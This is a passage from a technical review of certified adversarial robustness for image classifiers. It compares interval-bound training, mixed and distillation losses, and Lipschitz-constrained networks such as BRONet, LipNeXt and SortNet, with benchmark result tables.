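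The absolute values make the bounds loose. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy an input x, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but IBP treats the copies as independent and returns an interval of radius 2ε. If the output were their sum, the interval would be exact. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) proved that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, a designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100.

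IBP training pushes networks towards this restricted form. Mao and colleagues measured this using tightness, the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A four-layer network trained against PGD attacks at 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001, while the same network trained with IBP had a tightness of 0.803. The IBP-trained network had a clean accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for the PGD-trained network.

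Making networks larger has limited benefit. In randomly initialised networks, tightness falls with the square root of the width but exponentially with the depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images they could certify peaked at seven layers. Doubling the width of CNN-7 raised certified accuracy at 2/255 only from 55.85% to 56.18%.

### Why the loosest bounds train best

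In practice, training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, even though loose bounds restrict the network so severely. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained the same three-layer network on MNIST digits with different bounds and certified every result with the same complete verifier. At ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 91.23% with IBP and 90.04% with CROWN, whose bounds are tighter. At ε = 0.3, it was 77.23% with IBP and 66.69% with CROWN.

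*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this result to two properties of the bounds besides tightness: whether they change continuously with the weights, and how sensitive they are to small changes. A one-neuron example from Balauca and colleagues shows the problem with continuity. Let

f(x) = 1 + relu(x + w), for x between −1 and 1.

For any weight w up to 1, the true minimum of f is 1, and IBP finds it exactly. Basic CROWN puts a line of slope 0 or 1 below the ReLU, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. For w ≤ 0, the slope is 0 and the bound is also 1. For w between 0 and 1, the slope is 1 and the bound is only w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero. Just above zero, the gradient points towards larger w, even though a tiny decrease in w would restore the bound to 1.

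In a real network, one update to the weights can switch the slopes of many neurons, so the loss jumps during training. The sensitivity of the tighter bounds also gives the loss more poor local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. The relaxations are hard to repair because changes that improve one property often damage another.

### What intervals cannot certify

IBP also has limits that no training method can remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, with neighbours two units apart and alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly at every radius below 1, the radius at which neighbouring intervals touch. But for any ReLU network, there is a radius below 1 at which interval analysis fails to prove that the network classifies the points robustly.

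Mao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that sounds more encouraging. It establishes that ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function with IBP bounds of any desired precision. The theorems are compatible because a designer can choose a different network for each radius but cannot find one that works for all of them. Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. At radius α, intervals cannot certify any of them on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more alternating points, a threshold of nine points when α = 0.5.

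Mirman and colleagues use these results to explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the results can explain only part of it. The three-point theorem concerns intervals that almost touch, but photographs of different classes usually differ by far more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so their perturbation sets at 8/255 are well separated.

Tighter relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which piecewise-linear functions a network can represent in a form that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact only for monotonic ones, while the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex ones. With two variables, even the triangle relaxation is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). For example, the network y + relu(x − y) computes this function with one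 ReLU. When x and y are between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2. Training with CROWN or the triangle relaxation could therefore loosen the restrictions that IBP imposes, but not remove them.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tried to make tight bounds trainable by averaging out the jumps. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss L(θ) of a network with weights θ by

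L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + δ)], where δ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

This method adds noise to the network's weights, whereas randomized smoothing adds it to the image. Averaging the loss over this noise makes it continuous and differentiable everywhere, even where the original loss jumps, and makes its local minima shallower. If the noise level σ is too low, the bad minima remain, and if it is too high, the good ones are flattened too.

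Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues approximated it in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss on 256 randomly altered copies of the network and uses the differences to estimate which direction lowers the loss. It needs no gradients, so it can train with almost any verifier's bounds, but it is very slow. RGS averages the ordinary gradients of two altered copies. It is up to 40 times faster, but it may estimate the smoothed loss's gradient incorrectly if the original loss has jumps.

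With smoothing, training with tighter bounds worked better. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGPE reached 91.53% certified accuracy with CROWN bounds and 87.02% with the looser IBP bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained with CROWN bounds and RGS reached 59.34% certified and 72.64% clean accuracy. The best competing method on that network, MTL-IBP, reached 56.36% and 70.60%. Compared with MTL-IBP, accuracy under attack rose by 2.18 points and certified accuracy by 2.98, so smoothing raised robustness and narrowed the verification gap by 0.80 points.

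The main obstacle is that training CNN-7 with CROWN bounds still takes too much compute, and MTL-IBP on CNN-7 certifies more images than smoothing does on the smaller network. Smoothing also failed to help at larger radii. On the three-layer network at 8/255, smoothing using PGPE with CROWN bounds certified 22.19% of CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary IBP training certified 25.72%.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

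A cheaper solution keeps the IBP bounds but gives them less weight. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a loss expressive if one coefficient, α, raises it continuously from L_adv at α = 0 to L_IBP at α = 1. They proposed three such losses:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: (1 − α)L_adv + αL_IBP.
- CC-IBP averages the leads and then computes the loss: ln(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α)aᵢ + αbᵢ])).
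- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) × L_IBP^α.

SABR, an older method, also fits the definition. It finds an attack point, shifts it if necessary so that a box of radius αε around it fits inside the perturbation set, and computes the IBP loss over that box. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.25, the box has a radius of 2/255 and its centre lies within 6/255 of the original image.

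The same α can affect these losses quite differently. Suppose there is one wrong class, the lead under attack is 1 and the IBP bound on it is −5, so L_adv is 0.31 and L_IBP is 5.01. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.78 for MTL-IBP, 0.51 for CC-IBP and 0.41 for Exp-IBP. A very loose bound raises the MTL-IBP loss most, so MTL-IBP needs a smaller α.

For α below 1, these losses may fall below L*, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

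Increasing α, the weight on the bounds, steadily lowers clean accuracy. Certified accuracy under branch and bound tends to rise and then fall. When α is very small, the network resembles an adversarially trained one and the verifier runs out of time. When α is close to 1, the network is easy to verify but less robust. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best balance is near α = 0.01 at 2/255. At 8/255 it is near 0.5, because branch and bound is less effective with loose bounds at larger radii.

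The tightness measurements of Mao and colleagues follow the same pattern, in which a good verifier can make up for loose bounds at a radius of 2/255 but much less so at 8/255. IBP-R, which adds a light penalty on the IBP bounds to adversarial training, had a tightness of only 0.033 at 2/255 but certified 62.0% of images, compared with 51.3% for plain IBP. At 8/255, it certified 27.9% with a tightness of 0.124, while SABR certified 31.2% with a tightness of 0.950.

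The table compares CC-IBP with the best plain IBP results that De Palma and colleagues found in the literature, some of which come from wider networks.

| Data and ε | Clean, IBP | Clean, CC-IBP | Certified, IBP | Certified, CC-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% | 80.09% | 56.18% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 53.71% | 34.97% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.40% | 38.61% | 19.92% | 26.39% |

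Careful tuning seems to matter more than the choice of loss function. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on TinyImageNet, it scored several points higher than in previously published results and performed about as well as their own loss functions.

At 2/255, the most accurate approximation of L* did not train the best network, although many researchers had assumed that mixed losses work because they approximate L* more accurately. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating L* on 100 validation images, running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each lead. The best-performing α gave a loss above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because the estimate is itself an upper bound on L*, only the result at 2/255 is conclusive.

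### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, so they may have learned features worth copying. De Palma used this idea in CC-Dist, the method behind his teacher-student experiment in the first section. The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer.

Let h(x) be the student's features and t(x) the teacher's. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t(x) however an attacker changes the image, so the quantity to minimise is the worst-case feature loss

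R*(x) = max ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖², over all x′ in the perturbation set.

The teacher sees only the clean image, while the student must match its features on the perturbed versions. Computing R* exactly is intractable, but it has a lower and an upper bound like those on L*. Evaluating the distance at an attack point x_adv gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, IBP supplies an interval from lⱼ to uⱼ for each student feature, and the loss assumes that every feature sits at the end farther from the teacher's value:

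R_IBP = Σ max{(lⱼ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ − tⱼ)²}.

CC-Dist interpolates between the bounds by shrinking each interval towards the student's feature at the attack point. It replaces lⱼ and uⱼ in the formula with (1 − α)hⱼ(x_adv) + αlⱼ and (1 − α)hⱼ(x_adv) + αuⱼ. Suppose a feature equals 0.6 under attack, IBP limits it to between 0 and 2, and the teacher's value is 0.5. The loss is 0.01 at the attack point and 2.25 with the full interval. With α = 0.1, the interval shrinks to between 0.54 and 0.74, and the loss is about 0.06.

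The complete objective is

L_CC-Dist = L_CC-IBP(α) + βR(α),

where R(α) is the loss over the shrunken intervals. Both terms use the same α. Since the last layer is linear, the shrunken feature intervals determine exactly the mixed leads in the CC-IBP loss, so the terms act on the same quantities. De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features. At 2/255, a larger β kept raising clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, much as it does with α.

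The table gives means over six training runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Data and ε | Measure | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Clean | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 81.59 ± 0.15% |
| | Under attack | 69.03 ± 0.31% | 70.62 ± 0.17% |
| | Certified | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 55.18 ± 0.25% |
| | Under attack | 36.06 ± 0.42% | 36.40 ± 0.35% |
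| | Certified | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Clean | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 43.86 ± 0.21% |
| | Under attack | 30.00 ± 0.25% | 32.30 ± 0.07% |
| | Certified | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Clean | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 28.62 ± 0.94% |
| | Under attack | 16.75 ± 0.52% | 18.35 ± 0.69% |
| | Certified | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on both larger datasets, all three measures improved by more than the uncertainty, but at 8/255 only clean accuracy did. Versions of the method for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R also raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but only the MTL-IBP version clearly improved certified accuracy. Teachers with ordinary training gave worse results, so the benefit depends on the teacher's robustness.

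Melis and colleagues, whose student imitates the teacher's output probabilities, used a loss called AD-CERT:

(1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + αL_IBP.

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. Minimizing it gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to a frog and 5% to a truck, the target gap between the student's frog and truck logits is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. In ordinary adversarial training, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

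On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues list CC-Dist's published results as 64.60% and 81.55%, so AD-CERT's certified accuracy was about half a point higher and its clean accuracy over two points lower. They also report a larger advantage of 5.40 points over their own rerun of CC-Dist, which certified only 59.80%. They used AD-CERT's settings for that rerun and acknowledge that more tuning could shrink the difference. The comparison with the published results is probably fairer, although the two groups used different verifiers.

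### Which part of the gap each method narrowed

De Palma's teacher at 2/255, which has 73.26% accuracy under attack, is a common reference for CNN-7 networks trained in different ways. The IBP figures in the table are from Balauca and colleagues.

| Training method | Under attack | Certified | Training gap | Verification gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 56.10% | 55.99% | 17.16 | 0.11 | 17.27 |
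| CC-IBP | 69.03% | 63.51% | 4.23 | 5.52 | 9.75 |
| CC-Dist | 70.62% | 64.43% | 2.64 | 6.19 | 8.83 |
| AD-CERT | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.87 | 3.31 | 8.18 |

Mixing attacks with bounds made by far the largest difference. It cut the training gap by almost 13 points, but it also made networks harder to verify, which opened a verification gap of more than 5 points. CC-Dist narrowed the training gap further and widened the verification gap, with a little over half of its gain in accuracy under attack carrying over to certified accuracy. That share was half on TinyImageNet and about a third on ImageNet64. AD-CERT has a smaller verification gap than CC-IBP and a slightly larger training gap. No method in the table beats plain IBP on the verification gap, so all the net progress since IBP has come from narrowing the training gap. Better verifiers still contribute to that progress because they let trainers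 use a smaller α.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved. Melis and colleagues list 35.28% for plain IBP, while CC-Dist averages 35.05% and AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. Clean accuracy has improved more, from 48.51% with IBP to 55.18% with CC-Dist.

An experiment by Melis and colleagues suggests why the training gap persists. They trained students with only the distillation term of AD-CERT, without IBP bounds. At radius 8/255, this student scored 41.64% under attack and 77.08% on clean images, close to its teacher. The AD-CERT student, which had a slightly different teacher, scored 36.69% and 53.69%. The network can evidently come close to its teacher's performance, but adding the IBP bounds lowers its accuracy by about 5 points under attack and 23 points on clean images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, since the Lipschitz network SortNet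 achieves higher certified accuracy.

### Certified training as an empirical defence

Including bounds in the training loss can also improve robustness to attacks in networks that won't be certified. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack takes a lot of compute, so many people instead use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Networks trained this way can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they still resist FGSM but their accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. This failure is closely linked to sharp bends in the loss within the perturbation set, which cause a single gradient step to miss the inputs that fool the network. Keeping IBP bounds tight during training discourages these bends.

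In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues added MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP to FGSM training of an 18-layer residual network. Both prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 24/255. Their own penalty, ForwAbs, also prevented it, with less computation. It multiplies the input radius by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, as IBP does, but leaves out the ReLUs, so it needs only one extra pass through the network.

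They then trained CNN-7 for longer and tuned each method for accuracy under attack. The table shows AutoAttack accuracies averaged over five runs. N-FGSM is a version of FGSM that adds noise to delay the collapse, and both Exp-IBP and ForwAbs build on it.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
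| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Plain IBP, which uses no attacks in training, beat ten-step PGD at 24/255. Simple interval bounds also certified 16.56% of the test images, more than the PGD-trained network classified correctly under attack. The gap between certified and empirical robustness has therefore closed for this architecture and radius. However, the level reached is of little practical use, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be certified on 10% of CIFAR-10. IBP's smaller lead at 16/255 is within measurement uncertainty, and at 8/255 it is more than 10 points behind.

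The approach worked less well on harder data and deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PGD training stayed ahead of every method based on bounds. On the 18-layer network, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting on photographs of house numbers at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone had avoided it. That network's IBP loss at the start of training was more than 10 billion times that of the shallower CNNs. This makes MTL-IBP very hard to tune, because a small α gives the bounds almost no influence and a larger one makes training unstable.

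## Do networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better, and does scale help?

Lipschitz networks limit the sensitivity of every layer by design, whereas certified training has to bound a network whose layers may be very sensitive. Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 perturbations have grown to two billion parameters, and their certified accuracy is still rising with size. Those for ℓ∞ perturbations have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but trail certified training at smaller radii.

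### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and suppose that F has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm. A change δ to the input then moves the whole list by a Euclidean distance of at most ‖δ‖. If the correct score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ ‖δ‖², which implies a + b ≤ √2‖δ‖. The lead of the correct class, which researchers usually call the margin, therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the size of the change. A margin of m gives a certified radius of

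r = m/√2,

or m/(√2L) if the Lipschitz constant is L. This is a larger radius than the general rule in the first section gives, because that rule let both scores move by the full amount at once.

The usual test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.283, which just covers 72/255, while covering 108/255 requires a margin of 0.6. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because it would also multiply L by ten.

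These radii are smaller than they look. An attacker who spreads a change of 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR image can move each colour value by only about 0.65/255, which is less than the 1/255 step between adjacent colour levels.

### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it is exact only if the vector each layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

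Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only 0.000007.

Ordinary networks are also in fact sensitive to small input changes. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) found that a 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image, but that the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. A better estimate of L could therefore not certify the ordinary network beyond about 0.07.

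Orthogonal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors, so for any number of them in a row, the product of their Lipschitz constants is exact and equals 1. Dividing each ordinary weight matrix by its norm would also give a valid bound of 1, but most directions would then shrink at every layer, leaving a deep network with little signal or gradient. ReLUs cause a similar loss by setting negative values to zero, so many Lipschitz networks replace them with MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs and keeps them all.

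The attention layers in transformers don't fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Some modified versions do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### BRONet: orthogonal layers and a loss that shares out the margin

Training changes the weights at every step, so designers need a way to keep the constant under control. LiResNet, a residual network that serves as the usual baseline, estimates the constant of each block and penalises large values. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, made most layers of their network, BRONet, orthogonal by construction. Each layer learns an unconstrained matrix V, with more rows than columns, and computes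 its weights as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and BRONet applies the formula to each of those matrices.

Older orthogonal layers rely on approximations. SOC truncates an infinite series, and LOT computes a matrix square root iteratively. If the approximation stops too early, the layer's Lipschitz constant can exceed 1 and the certificate may be false. BRONet uses a formula that doesn't require such iteration.

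A network with a constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero, so the loss has to enlarge them. The logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by a temperature T. With two classes and the chosen offset of 2, p reaches only 0.5 when the margin is 2, so the loss keeps pushing the margin up long after the answer is correct. The factor (1 − p)^β fades this pressure out. With β = 5, it is 0.59 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.5. The temperature also matters, since dividing the scores by T is equivalent to scaling the Lipschitz constant by 1/T, as *LiST* (2026) observes.

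The fading is useful because a very large margin at one image limits the margins at nearby images of other classes. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. Lai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on a margin-based training loss. The bound rises as the network's capacity falls, and a small Lipschitz constant restricts that capacity. In their experiments no margin exceeded 2.0, even with a loss that rewarded larger margins more strongly.

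The annealing loss improved certified accuracy more than the new layers did. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, switching LiResNet to this loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling layer added 0.5 percentage points, and the orthogonal layers added another 0.5.

### LipNeXt: orthogonal weights at a billion parameters

BRONet has to recompute W from V throughout training, and its Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which GPUs handle less efficiently. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both problems. It stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and updates them directly.

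Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. LipNeXt's optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. It converts the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, then multiplies the current weights by the matrix exponential exp(A), which is orthogonal for any such A. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle.

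The exponential is slow to compute for large matrices, but large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of its series are enough. The shortest version is I + A + A²/2. For θ = 0.03, a step of I + A would stretch vectors by 0.045%, while the three-term version stretches them by about 0.00001%. These errors accumulate, so once per epoch the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

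LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and mixes them again. Without the shifts, certified accuracy fell to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels.

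The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it preserves the length of the input vector. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MaxMin after a suitable rotation. With the default β of 0.75, certified accuracy was half a point higher than with MaxMin.

The main benefit of these changes is speed. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, although the theorem behind its certificates assumes exact arithmetic.

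### What size adds on ImageNet

The table shows results on the full thousand-class ImageNet. A radius of 1 is the usual test for randomized smoothing, and few Lipschitz networks have results at that radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
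| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt had more than twice the clean accuracy of LiResNet, and its certified accuracy was 8.2 points higher. But the networks differ in design as well as size, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from scale.

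A second experiment varied only the network's size, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each of the four steps roughly doubled the number of parameters and added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped much less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 and 128 layers reached only 26.9% and 26.8%.

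Larger networks bring modest gains on the full dataset. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added as much, gaining ten more points would require about 400 billion parameters, though one doubling is weak evidence of a trend. At radius 36/255, BRONet trained with two million generated images came within half a point of a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size.

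### Why certified networks need generated data

On CIFAR-10, a larger network alone can lower certified accuracy. The table shows certified accuracy at the three usual radii, with and without extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
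| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. This is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving its margins on the training images while its robustness on new images declines. Adding generated data raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points.

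*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers a theoretical reason why robustness needs more data than accuracy does. In its example problem, each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn how the label depends on the large ones. Each combination of large coordinates has an arbitrary label, so a robust classifier can only guess on combinations missing from the training set. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier trained on this data has an average accuracy below 51%, even though a perfect robust classifier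 exists.

Photographs are less extreme, but they have a similar structure. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 images that account for only a tiny part of the variation between images but still allow accurate classification. Robust networks can't use these directions. According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the training set in Prach and Lampert's measurements.

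Generated images seem to help less than real ones. Adding four million generated images to BRONet's training set made it about 81 times larger, or more than six doublings, but raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 7.7 points. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on a robust boundary instead of a few hard images. Training on generated images alone led to overfitting and worse results.

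*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that adding generated images to the training data also works as a regulariser, meaning it reduces overfitting. Removing dropout, another regulariser, from the ℓ∞ network SortNet lowered its certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% on the original data. With generated images added, removing dropout raised certified accuracy from 41.32% to 41.78%.

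Researchers disagree about whether capacity or data is the main constraint. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) argued that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, and the annealing loss is also based on the idea that capacity is limited. But Prach and Lampert showed that such networks can fit the training set robustly and still fail on new images. The LipNeXt results suggest that the answer depends on the dataset. Data is the main constraint on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, while wider networks keep improving on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million.

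### Do ℓ2 networks resist ℓ∞ attacks?

Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet-L, the 68-million-parameter version trained without generated data, with ℓ∞ changes, which it was not designed to resist. Under AutoAttack at 2/255 it scored 68.8%, above the 65.8% published for SABR, which is designed for ℓ∞. At 8/255 it scored 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for SABR. Its ℓ2 robustness therefore transfers well to small ℓ∞ changes but poorly to larger ones.

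The certificates transfer worse to ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, and this is slightly more than the largest ℓ2 radius tested. BRONet-L can therefore certify at most 42.5% of images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, at least 26 points below its accuracy under attack. Even the largest LipNeXt can certify at most 55.8%, while the best certified training methods reach about 65% without generated data. At 8/255, the necessary ℓ2 radius of 1.74 would require a margin of 2.46, above the ceiling of 2.0 that Lai and colleagues observed.

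### Networks designed for ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ certificate needs a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in that norm. A margin of m then gives a radius of m/2, by the general rule in the first section. For a linear neuron, the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1.

This restriction is severe. Suppose a network has to decide whether any of d black-or-white pixels is white. If a neuron spreads its weight evenly, one white pixel changes its output by only 1/d, but can change the maximum of the pixels by 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proved that for simple logical functions like this one, no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on some datasets. Standard networks here have linear layers with an activation applied to each value separately, and the result holds for any size and any such activation.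 With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the limit is about 0.0006, although a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a radius of 0.5 exists.

ℓ∞-distance networks avoid the limit by replacing the weighted sum. Each neuron outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a learned reference point,

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any w and can represent a maximum. SortNet generalises this neuron. It adds a learned offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and adds them up with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. For the values 5, 3 and 1 with ρ = 0.5, the output is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375.

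Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, but training can avoid it by randomly dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the largest one left. On average, this equals the weighted sum of the sorted values. Training SortNet on CIFAR-10 took about 14 seconds per epoch, which was faster than any other certified training method that Zhang and colleagues timed.

The table compares the best SortNet in each setting with CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method from the previous section. Neither used generated data.

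| Data and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet clean | SortNet certified | CC-Dist clean | CC-Dist certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

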